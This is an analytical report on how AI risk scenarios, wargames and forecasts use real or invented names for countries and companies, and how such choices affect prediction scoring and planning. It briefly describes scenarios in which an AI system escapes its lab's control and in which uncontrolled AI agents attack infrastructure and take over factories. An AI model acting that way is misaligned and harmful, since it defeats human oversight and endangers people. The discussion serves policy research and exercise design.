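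Defenders of the IPCC also point out that findings deleted from the summary usually survive in the chapters. The income figures did, and a specialist could find them within minutes, but a minister who reads only the summary would not know to look. This defence applies only partly to AI, because the AI Safety Report does not summarise a longer set of chapters. Its references can still lead readers to some of the omitted details. For example, the source for the unnamed "threat actor" is Anthropic's own account, which names China. Readers cannot trace the military scenarios left out of the UN panel's report in the same way, because the panel never assessed them.

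## Real and invented actors in scenarios and wargames

The UN panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI, but wargames and forecasts written as stories often deal with them. Their writers can also invent a country or company when naming a real one would cause trouble, which the panel cannot do.

### How to build a wargame

*Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes wargames as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. Armed forces use them for training, and think tanks use them to study how officials might handle a crisis that has never happened.

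Suppose a government wants a wargame about an invented theft, in which Vastria's spies steal Corvane's AI model by getting in through the insurer Tellmark. The government must first choose a question for the game to answer, and diplomacy can interfere even with that choice. It may replace "How should we respond if Vastria steals a model?" with "How should we respond to a major theft?" because Vastria is a trading partner.

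When the government sponsors a wargame, it may pay an outside firm to design it, run it and write the report. An article in Defense One (2022) complained that the Pentagon contracts out much of this work. A firm that wants the next contract has reason to avoid annoying its client, just as a think tank has reason to avoid annoying a donor. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), by the same writers as the Defense One article and published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), blamed bad data and "institutional and personal bias" for the faults of many wargame reports.

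The designers then write the scenario and choose the roles. They can rename Vastria in the scenario, but a missing role is harder to notice than a changed name. If nobody plays Corvane, nobody may point out that its managers could hide the theft from the government to protect a sale. If the rules allow sanctions and cyberattacks but give players no power over Corvane's government contracts, the players probably won't discuss whether Corvane deserves to keep those contracts.

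Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. A single facilitator or a neutral group called a "white cell" can decide, or the designers can supply a matrix that helps to score each action by the resources behind it. A facilitator who expects the sponsor to dislike a humiliating defeat could rule that Vastria's attack on the ports fails. Finally, somebody writes a report, and the sponsor may publish all of it, part of it or none of it.

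A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan, while a tabletop exercise, in which players sit and talk through a crisis, may need only an afternoon. Most of the AI games that researchers have described in public are short, which gives designers a practical reason to use real countries. Players already know roughly how strong China is and who its rivals are, but they would need a briefing on an invented country.

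### Who has a name in five AI scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of a race between an American and a Chinese company to build AI that surpasses people at everything. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, contains five scenarios with two endings each.

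Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues developed at Oxford and Cambridge. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of America's top security officials during an AI crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise, Robot Insurgency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation the institute held in Washington that April.

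| | Countries | AI companies | Reason or purpose the designers gave | Who ran it or paid | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Real | Invented: OpenBrain (American) and DeepCent (Chinese) | To avoid singling out any one existing company | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | The whole scenario |
| Centre for Future Generations | Real, except for an unnamed EU member state | Invented, including FrontierAI (American) and UnboundAI (Chinese) | To help policymakers prepare for several futures | The centre | The scenarios, the method and a list of advisers |
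| Intelligence Rising | Real: the United States and China | Real, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu | To explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks | Clients paid for 22 of 43 games | A paper on what three facilitators learned |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Real, but players don't know at first who attacked | Unnamed | To study how officials respond to an attack of uncertain origin | RAND, from its own income and gifts | A report that doesn't name the players |
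| Institute for Security and Technology | Real, including China | Unnamed: "a frontier AI lab" | To mirror a real crisis | The institute; a foundation funds the follow-up research | A short summary |

The United States and China appear under their own names in all five, but only Intelligence Rising uses the names of real AI companies. A think tank risks little by naming China, but it may need AI companies' staff as players or advisers, and sometimes their money. That could make its writers more careful about naming a company than a country.

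Writers may also name real countries but invent companies for reasons unrelated to commercial or diplomatic sensitivities. Only the United States and China are serious candidates to lead in AI, so a writer describing a race between states can hardly choose anyone else. Several companies could be in front two years from now, so a writer who picks one will probably be wrong.

The innocent explanation fits AI 2027 well. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors only three to nine months behind, so its writers had no strong reason to say which real company OpenBrain was. Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though refusing put his shares at risk, so he is unlikely to have invented a company to stay on good terms with his former employer.

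Some readers took OpenBrain to be OpenAI because the names are similar. Others objected that a single invented leader hid how close OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were to one another, and how much they differed. Those differences could matter a great deal in a crisis. Outside trustees have a say over Anthropic's board, and Google DeepMind belongs to a company with a huge advertising business. Unless readers know which of these arrangements OpenBrain has, they can't tell who could stop its chief executive.

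An arms race scenario from the Centre for Future Generations closely resembles the theft from Corvane. In it, China's Ministry of State Security steals several models from FrontierAI with the help of an insider who has worked there for two years. The ministry is real, but FrontierAI is invented, so readers can't tell which company should be looking for a spy.

Its treatment of chipmakers is uneven. The centre names the Chinese company SMIC as the one Beijing orders to concentrate on AI chips, but when war breaks out, the factories that explode belong to "the leading Taiwanese semiconductor manufacturer". The vaguer phrase is probably a matter of style rather than tact towards TSMC, because the centre names TSMC in its explanation of its method, in a passage about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

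The unnamed EU country is not a villain either. Its best AI company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders in 2025. Naming the country would have flattered one government and perhaps irritated the other 26, which would be a mild diplomatic reason to leave it unnamed. It also may not represent any particular member state.

Pressure from companies is unlikely to explain the invented companies. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct ties to industry from its group of 20 outside experts, to stay independent of commercial interests. But the group included Kokotajlo, one of his colleagues and a RAND researcher, and the centre's staff met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's drafts. The writers may have picked up naming habits from one another. If so, the five designs are weaker evidence of a general pattern than five independent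 designs would be.

A scenario can name real countries but leave out how likely its events are. In one ending of *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the centre's scenarios, China lands troops on Taiwan in the summer of 2028. The centre considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility rather than about which was most likely. Readers therefore can't tell whether the writers thought the chance of an invasion was 2 percent or 40 percent.

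Intelligence Rising shows that AI companies can tolerate real names in a game. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, and each team can keep some of its moves secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, four of them for AI companies. They reported that players in company roles tended to stress safety when speaking to governments but often neglected it in private. A company would dislike being named in that finding, but it describes players in general, not any particular firm.

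The paper also contains conclusions that could annoy governments. The facilitators had become more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They also thought that a shift to the right in American elections could damage AI policy. A sponsor concerned about diplomatic relations would probably have cut both conclusions.

The games are weak evidence of how real governments and companies would behave. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place at meetings of effective altruists, a movement very concerned about AI.

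In its exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology named China as the possible discoverer of AGI but did not name the company where an AI system might have escaped control. OpenAI announced a grant to the institute 16 months after the exercise, so the grant is poor evidence of a motive for leaving the company unnamed. The exercise was about how agencies such as the CIA and the State Department handle doubtful intelligence, and any leading AI company would have served that purpose.

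RAND's donors for this work include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported research on AI catastrophe. The exercise ends with the discovery that AI agents nobody controls carried out the attack, and Smith and colleagues write that they chose to emphasise this risk. A donor who fears runaway AI would like that choice. RAND says it started the work independently and that donors do not influence its findings, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. As with other grants, the donors may have found researchers who shared their concern.

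Smith and colleagues describe their four runs in some detail, but such reports cover only some of the games that are run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre that runs those games has held hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and foreign partners.

### The exercise that named China

Armed forces have more reason than think tanks to disguise an enemy, because outsiders treat an exercise as a sign of what a government plans to do. Every two years, American and Japanese commanders and their staffs practise running a crisis in Keen Edge, a computer-simulated exercise. In February 2024, Kyodo News reported that the two countries had named China as the hypothetical enemy for the first time in that year's exercise. The Japan Times (2024) attributed this to Japanese government sources and said that the countries had previously used a provisional name for the enemy.

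Planners also used to disguise the geography by altering their maps slightly, to avoid a backlash if the plans leaked (Taipei Times, 2024). In 2024 they used real maps, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing warns of ‘heavy price’ for ‘obstructing China’s reunification’ with Taiwan*.

The disguise can't have hidden much from China. Two days before Kyodo's report, when the American command had released nothing about the scenario, an analyst told Stars and Stripes (2024) that Keen Edge was "almost by definition directed at China". The United States and Japan had named China as a major threat in a joint statement a year earlier, according to VOA's *US, Japan Accelerate War Drills to Deter China* (2024).

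A provisional name for the enemy let officials deny which country an exercise was about, even when it was obvious. On 25 January, General Yoshihide Yoshida, the head of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, told reporters that the exercise was not aimed at a particular country. If Kyodo's sources were right, his denial was misleading, though it would have been technically correct if the scenario had used an invented enemy.

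After the report, China expressed "grave concerns" to Japan. Its embassy in Washington accused Japan and the United States of a Cold War mentality and warned that anyone who obstructed reunification with Taiwan would pay "a heavy price". The Pentagon replied that it does not discuss exercise scenarios. The visible consequences were therefore limited to angry statements. China might have reacted angrily to an exercise about Taiwan whatever the enemy was called, and nobody outside the governments knows what it said in private.

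In return, the commanders could rehearse a specific conflict. The Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published details of the scenario in April 2025, and The Asia Business Daily summarised them in *"If China Invades 'Daeman'..." US and Japan Conduct War Games*. In the scenario, Japanese fighters fired anti-ship missiles at a Chinese landing fleet in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese troops landed on Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. On an altered map, a missile might reach a fleet that would be out of range in reality.

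The leak also supports using invented names, since sponsors should expect a real name to come out even if the scenario is secret. Japan is believed to have classified the scenario under its secrecy law, yet newspapers named the enemy before the exercise ended.

Diplomatic sensitivities can involve allies too. After a joint naval exercise with South Korea, the American command for the region listed the location as the "Sea of Japan". South Korea calls the same water the East Sea, and its defence ministry asked for a change. The Americans replaced the label with "At Sea", according to The Asia Business Daily. The softening is very clear in this case because the old wording, the new wording and the request are all public. It did almost no harm, since everyone involved knew where the ships had been.

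### Who can read the results

Officials can't use a classified report they can't find, even if it keeps all the real names. In 2023 GAO found "barriers to accessing wargame data" within the US Defense Department. Different parts of the department stored their results in systems that did not share data, and they did not tell one another about the games they were planning. None of the five military services had standard training or qualifications for wargame designers, and the department had not assessed the risks of relying on outside providers. GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

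Incompatible computer systems and ordinary bureaucratic habits are enough to explain these problems, and GAO did not blame diplomacy or contractors' commercial interests for them. But poor access makes softened accounts harder to detect, because a reader needs at least two accounts of a game to notice that one leaves something out.

The Pentagon began a central collection of wargames in 2015. According to a Modern War Institute article written before GAO's review, it covered over 750 past and planned games, with summaries of more than 600 and full reports on more than 100. So for most games, an official in another department could read only a summary. If the summary described a country only as "a regional adversary", the official would have to find the organisers and ask which one it was.

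More than 800 officials had looked at entries over 14,000 times. Of those views, 73 percent came from organisations that had not run the game in question, so these readers could not rely on their own memory of what "Red" had stood for.

### Whether names change decisions

RAND's exercise illustrates how much naming an attacker can matter to officials. It opens after a cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players must advise the president without knowing who did it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

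In all four runs, the players argued about who was responsible, and their advice depended on the answer:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to get forces ready before China could move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI system had done it alone, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down computer networks.

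The damage was the same in each case. The players thought the United States could not prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess would have been very harmful.

Some of their advice applied whoever the attacker was. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to disable dangerous robots. People who build defences, like Corvane's security team, can work without knowing who the attacker is, but those who must decide whom to threaten and whom to call need to know.

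The exercise had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. It had no comparison group that played a version naming the attacker from the start. The first briefing also referred to suspect states, so the players did not come up with China entirely on their own.

Survey experiments offer better control, though their participants are ordinary people instead of officials. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey (2018) studied what people assume about a country when a researcher leaves out its name. They ran four experiments, and the main one extended a well-known study of whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Participants read about an unnamed country, described as a democracy in only some versions. The researchers then asked about things the text had not mentioned, such as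 where the country was.

Describing an unnamed country as a democracy changed people's answers about its location. They had filled in the missing details with whatever seemed to fit the description. Encouraging them to think in the abstract did not prevent this. Adding details helped with those details and closely related ones, but people still guessed about the rest.

A scenario writer who replaces Vastria with "a well-resourced state" should expect the same. A reader who learns that the state has a large army, a powerful intelligence service and a quarrel over a nearby island will have a country in mind. The experiments show that the description affects the guess, but not that readers guess the country the writer meant, and two readers may well guess differently.

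In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2022), Ryan Brutger, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested more directly whether names and details affect results. In survey experiments, they varied whether they called a situation hypothetical, who the actors were, and how much background they gave. Calling the situation hypothetical made no substantial difference. Extra background weakened the effects they were testing, presumably because it gave people other things to think about. The actors' identity changed the results in some situations but not others.

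That mixed finding fits what happened at RAND. A name should matter most when people already have strong beliefs about the actor and those beliefs affect the decision, such as whether to fight China or cooperate with it. It should matter much less for a decision about backup power supplies. But in both sets of experiments, people answered questions alone and had nothing at stake. A group of officials who know the real country's forces and leaders might react more strongly to its name, or might set their feelings aside more easily.

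Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which makes it easy to change a name and run the same scenario again. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on matters such as military escalation and alliances. All the models showed some bias by country, often recommending less aggressive action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Newer models have since replaced all seven and may have different biases.

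Invented names are one way to limit such bias. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight nations named after colours. All five models tended to escalate conflicts. Because the nations were invented, beliefs about a particular real country are a less likely cause. But researchers can learn little from invented nations about what a model would advise in a crisis over Taiwan.

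### Whether to invent a name

The usual argument for an invented country is that it keeps players from acting out a stereotype. Intelligence Rising shows why a designer might worry about this, since even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Teams usually split into national blocs, and the facilitators judged that players made China more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk. This difference could reflect Chinese policy, or just what the mostly British and American players believed about China.

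An invented name may not solve this problem, because players who decide that "Redland" is China will bring the same beliefs to it. It can also create a new problem if half the players picture China and the other half Russia, since they may disagree about what Redland would do without realising they have different countries in mind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warned of the same kind of misunderstanding in experts' risk estimates.

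A better argument for inventing an enemy is that people speak more freely about one. An official may hesitate to recommend a strike on China in front of colleagues because the remark could reach a newspaper. But a designer can also address this by keeping the real countries and leaving out the players' names, as RAND did. That protects the players, though it wouldn't help a defence ministry running its own exercise, because the ministry would still have to answer for the scenario.

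Inventing companies may make players franker than inventing countries does. Someone who works for OpenAI and has to play its chief executive may feel obliged to defend the company. The same person could play the head of an invented company, such as OpenBrain, and run it badly without embarrassing anyone. No published game has tested this, but a test would be easy to run. A company could have half its teams play under its own name and half under an invented one, then compare how often each group hid a safety problem from the government.

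The third argument is that an invented name limits the damage from a leak, and Keen Edge partly supports this. The name gives little protection if everyone can guess the country, as people did when Palo Alto Networks left China out of its hacking report. But governments often find even an obvious disguise useful, because it lets the other side pretend not to have noticed.

The balance therefore depends on who is writing. A defence ministry has to deal with the country it is preparing to fight, and an invented name may help it avoid a diplomatic dispute. The invented name also makes the scenario less realistic, and by 2024 Japan and the United States had apparently decided that the loss of realism was no longer worthwhile. An independent think tank that writes about AI has much less to fear from a foreign government, and if it invented countries it would lose the real alliances, chip factories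 and geography that make its scenario useful. It has a better case for inventing companies, since nobody knows which will be ahead, but it should say who owns the invented company and who can dismiss its chief executive.

A designer who invents a name for a country or company can check its effect by asking players after the game to write down, before they compare notes, which real one they had in mind. Dafoe and colleagues asked their survey participants similar questions. If everyone writes "China", the name "Redland" may have protected the sponsor but did little to keep beliefs about China out of the game. If the answers differ, the players were responding to different enemies, and this needs to be in the report before anyone draws a lesson from their decisions.

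## Whether softened scenarios predict less well

A wargame scenario only has to be believable to its players. If a scenario is used for forecasting, people must also be able to tell afterwards whether it came true, and it must be more accurate than a guess.

A claim is scorable if two people who disagree about AI would still score it the same way once its date has passed. It usually needs an event, a threshold and a deadline. "By the end of 2028, a foreign state steals a frontier company's best model" comes close, though someone would have to decide what counts as proof. The pooled version of the Corvane theft, in which "sophisticated actors may seek to acquire advanced AI capabilities", isn't scorable, because no event could contradict it.

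### The Brier score

If a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

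Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone steals a frontier company's best model by the end of 2028. Her manager, worried about a client, changes "30 percent" to "a serious possibility". The analyst's judgement is the same, but the formula now has no number to use, so readers have to supply their own, and their numbers may differ widely. Philip Tetlock's forecasting slides, *How much better can we get*, give a range of 22 to 89 percent for the similar phrase "a real possibility".

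| What the reader believes | Score if there is no theft | Score if there is a theft | Average score if the true chance is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, as the analyst meant | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 22 percent | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 55 percent, near the middle of the range | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 89 percent | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

If the true chance is p and the reader believes q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no reader can avoid it, and the second comes from the misunderstanding. A reader who settles near the middle of Tetlock's range does slightly worse than one who ignores the analyst and says 50 percent.

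*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would read it as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement.

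### What vague words cost

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they use words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run for an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The volunteers had answered in percentages, so the researchers rounded each answer to the middle of a broader category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

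With only two categories, every forecast is rounded to 25 or 75 percent. This is about as precise as "we assess that", which implies only that something is more likely than not. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven correspond to an official list of phrases for American intelligence analysts, in which each phrase has a fixed probability range.

| Forecasters | Seven phrases | Three levels | Two levels |
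|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% worse | 7.3% worse | 22.1% worse |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2 percent) | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

These figures are medians across the questions. The averages for everyone were 12 percent with three levels and 31 percent with two.

The best forecasters lost the most from rounding, partly because they started with low scores. Someone who rightly gives an event a 2 percent chance scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Many AI catastrophes would be very rare, at least in any one year.

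The result for seven phrases shows that cautious writers lose very little accuracy by using words instead of numbers, if each phrase has a published range and there are enough phrases. But the study probably understates the loss when phrases have no ranges, because its rounding always put a forecast in the correct category. Kennedy had to guess the category as well as the probability within it.

The study is a limited guide to AI scenarios. On average, people made their forecasts only 76 days before the question closed, and the tournament's organisers wrote every question so that they could judge the answer. Nobody has run a test of this size on AI forecasts that look several years ahead.

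### Why a longer story is less likely

Critics of detailed scenarios have a good argument of their own, which is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Take the 30 percent chance of a theft. Suppose that if there is a theft, there is a 60 percent chance that Vastria is the thief, and that if Vastria is the thief, there is a 30 percent chance that Corvane is the victim:

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.054

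The whole story has a chance of about 5 percent. If the route through Tellmark is one of two equally likely routes, the chance drops below 3 percent. People still often find the longer story more convincing, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. An author who removes the names can truthfully say that the scenario is now more likely to come true.

But a reader can still learn more from the longer story. Suppose ten states could carry out the theft and five companies could be the victim. A reader who knew only the 30 percent might spread it evenly over the 50 possible pairs, giving each pair 0.6 percent. The longer story gives Vastria and Corvane 5.4 percent, nine times as much. If the author's numbers are reasonably accurate, the shorter version leaves out valuable information.

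An author can get the benefits of both by printing all three numbers. If a state other than Vastria commits the theft, readers can score the 30 percent and the 60 percent separately and ignore the figure for Corvane, which applied only to a theft by Vastria.

Brier scores can mislead when they are used to compare forecasts of different events. If there is no theft, the 5.4 percent forecast scores 0.003 and the 30 percent forecast scores 0.09, so the longer story looks about thirty times better, but only because its question was easier. Anyone can get excellent scores by giving low probabilities to hundreds of strange stories, so a fair comparison needs forecasts of the same event.

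### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027 is the most thoroughly checked AI scenario. In February 2026 two of its writers published their own marks, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They had 15 numerical predictions to check, including these:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 74.5 percent |
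| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A value of $500 billion for the leading company in June | OpenAI reached it by October |

Lifland and Kokotajlo could not use the Brier score because the scenario gives no probabilities for these events. Instead, they estimated that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the pace the story predicted. That average gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each prediction has equal weight, the median is 84 percent. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, but graders still have some freedom in how they weight even precise predictions.

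They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace, though they called some of these easy. One exception was the leader's margin over other American companies, which the scenario had put at 3 to 9 months and they now thought was only 0 to 2. They also calculated from their numerical marks that, at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65 percent describes 2025 only, and by spring 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his forecast for automated coding forward again.

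Putting a number on a prediction doesn't help if nobody can measure the quantity. The writers had predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. They lowered their estimate of the starting point after a METR study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and that revision made the prediction look worse. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that this made the grade unfairly harsh.

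Outsiders have graded the predictions more favorably than the writers did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the world was about one month behind the scenario, and that every prediction for August had "essentially" come true by the end of September. Taking six months to cover five is a pace of 83 percent, so this assessment is closer to the writers' own figures than it first seems. But it was too generous about SWE-bench, where the best score was only 81 percent at the end of the year.

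*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the scenario's writers, covers 53 predictions. In April 2026, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 could not yet be tested. The tracker groups the first three categories together, for a total of 27, but the 10 predictions rated "on track" are judgements about things that haven't happened yet. It also found that dangers were arriving earlier than the scenario's writers had expected, while general capabilities were mostly late. For example, the writers had predicted an AI skilled at finding unknown software flaws for early 2027, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about a year early.

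*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is another candid forecast that people have checked. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. *How did Leopold do* (2026) instead picks out revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter pointed out that it wasn't yet April, so the forecast was marked before its deadline.

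Precise forecasts are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten checkable predictions and scores them in the next, so its readers know how far to trust it. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not.

### What British officials wrote in 2023

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared five scenarios for 2030 in time for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2025) states that they "are not predictions". It gives them no probabilities and describes the use of AI in 2030 as low, medium or high. But each scenario has a list of turning points in 2025, 15 in all.

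Only five have a fairly clear answer. Two happened: companies in authoritarian states began to sell cheap, capable AI around the world, and competition between leading companies produced rapid progress. Three did not:

- a conflict that cut the supply of advanced chips from a key manufacturer
- a shortage of data centres that pushed developers towards narrower systems
- an "AI bust" that caused a brief financial crisis.

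Two out of five is not a bad score, because the scenarios were alternatives and could not all come true. It is fairer to check whether actual developments stayed within the range they covered. In the slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video. Real systems had passed that point by 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which GO-Science published to replace the earlier set, cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The bottom of the old range was too low, and readers can see this only because GO-Science had named specific tasks.

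A companion paper from the same period is much easier to mark. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* names no hostile state and excludes military risks, but it includes a yardstick that turns phrases into percentages. That makes it possible to calculate Brier scores, here from the middle of each range:

| Event by 2025 | Phrase and range | Did it happen? | Score |
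|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | No | 0.02 |
| Progress in AI slows down | Unlikely, 25–35% | No | 0.09 |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely, 25–35% | No | 0.09 |
| Larger and better language models appear | Almost certain, 95–100% | Yes | 0.001 |

The average of 0.05 is very good, but the four questions were fairly easy and picked with hindsight. The answer to the hacking question also depends on the word "fully", since AI did most of the work in the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Other claims in the paper can't be scored, such as the claim that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", which would be hard to disprove at any percentage.

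### Which omissions prevent scoring

Lifland and Kokotajlo invented the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one in their scenario. When they checked the scenario, they used OpenAI's revenue and valuation for OpenBrain without difficulty, which suggests that an invented company name doesn't make a scenario much harder to check.

The invented name "OpenBrain" did give the forecasters some freedom in grading their predictions. They took the best coding score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the revenue from OpenAI, so no single company had to match the story. A reader objected that they had not said which company was in the lead. With competitors only 0 to 2 months apart, a grader could choose whichever company fitted best. This matters little for a forecast about the industry's best score or highest revenue, but it would matter much more for a claim about how OpenBrain's managers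 behave, because one company might fit and the others might not.

The same reader complained about the word "frequently" in the prediction that companies would update their models frequently. The writers marked the prediction correct, but the reader had taken the word to mean every day or week. Nobody can settle that argument now, whereas a grader can use public figures to work out, at least roughly, who leads the industry.

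The British turning points show the same pattern. Three of the 15 leave an important party unnamed. Readers can still check the two about the "key manufacturer" and the "authoritarian states". The third is about how closely "hostile actors" follow open-source research, and it would be almost as hard to check if it named Russia.

Ten of the 15 turning points have no clear answer, mainly because they lack thresholds or measures. One is a "major architectural breakthrough". Companies made great progress by training models to reason before they answer, but people could disagree about whether that was a change of architecture. Another is that inflation lasts "longer than expected", with no mention of who expected what. All 15 share a date, but other breakthroughs in the scenarios come in "the late 2020s", so they can't be counted as late before 2030.

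This supports the idea that vague thresholds and mechanisms make scenarios predict much less well, while invented names make little difference. It doesn't show that commercial or diplomatic pressure caused the vagueness. GO-Science had a methodological reason to leave out probabilities, since it wanted officials to test policies against every scenario. A diplomatic motive is more plausible for the phrase "authoritarian states". The 2023 report named China in its evidence chapters but not in that scenario, and China attended the summit GO-Science was writing for. The 2026 scenarios name China repeatedly but still give no probabilities, which would have helped scoring more than names.

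Leaving a subject out altogether is worse for prediction than softening it. The companion paper made no claims about military AI, so nobody can assess its accuracy on that subject.

The evidence comes from only four texts, two of them from the British government in the same period. People are also more likely to grade scenarios that are easy to grade, which may be why several have graded AI 2027. Above all, none of these texts exists in both a full and a softened version, so nobody can compare the accuracy of the two. Redacted risk reports could eventually make that comparison possible, because California's SB 53 requires companies to keep the text they remove.

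## Whether softened scenarios are worse for planning

A scenario that nobody can score may still be useful if it leads someone to prepare differently. A missing detail matters for planning only if it would have changed what a reader bought, built or rehearsed.

### What a name is worth

Suppose a port operator expects one cyberattack next year and has money for one of two defences. Vastria usually gets in with stolen passwords, and a second invented state, Ostmere, usually bribes employees. Stronger login checks would stop only Vastria, and closer staff monitoring would stop only Ostmere. A successful attack would cost $10 million.

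If the operator is warned only about "a hostile state", it has no reason to prefer either defence, so it has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly and an expected loss of $5 million. If a fuller scenario gives a 70 percent chance that the attacker is Vastria, the operator buys login checks and its expected loss falls by $2 million, to $3 million.

Now suppose the operator could borrow money for a package that stops both attacks.

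| Extra cost of the package | Best choice without the name | Best choice with the name | Value of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Package | Package | Nothing |
| $4 million | Package | Login checks | $1 million |
| $6 million | Either single defence | Login checks | $2 million |

The port operator gains nothing from having the state named if it can protect against both states cheaply. It also would not need the name if the scenario gave a 70 percent chance of an attack with stolen passwords, because it is defending against the method of attack. An author who is afraid of offending Vastria can therefore cut the name and keep the method without making the scenario less useful to the operator.

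Naming the wrong attacker in a scenario is worse than naming none. If the true chance that Vastria is the attacker is only 30 percent, the operator who trusts the scenario has an expected loss of $7 million, which is more than if the operator had decided by coin toss.

A foreign ministry seldom has a single set of responses that would work for every possible attacker. In RAND's exercise, the attacker's identity mattered a great deal because the players' advice about China depended on it.

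### Testing a policy by writing it out

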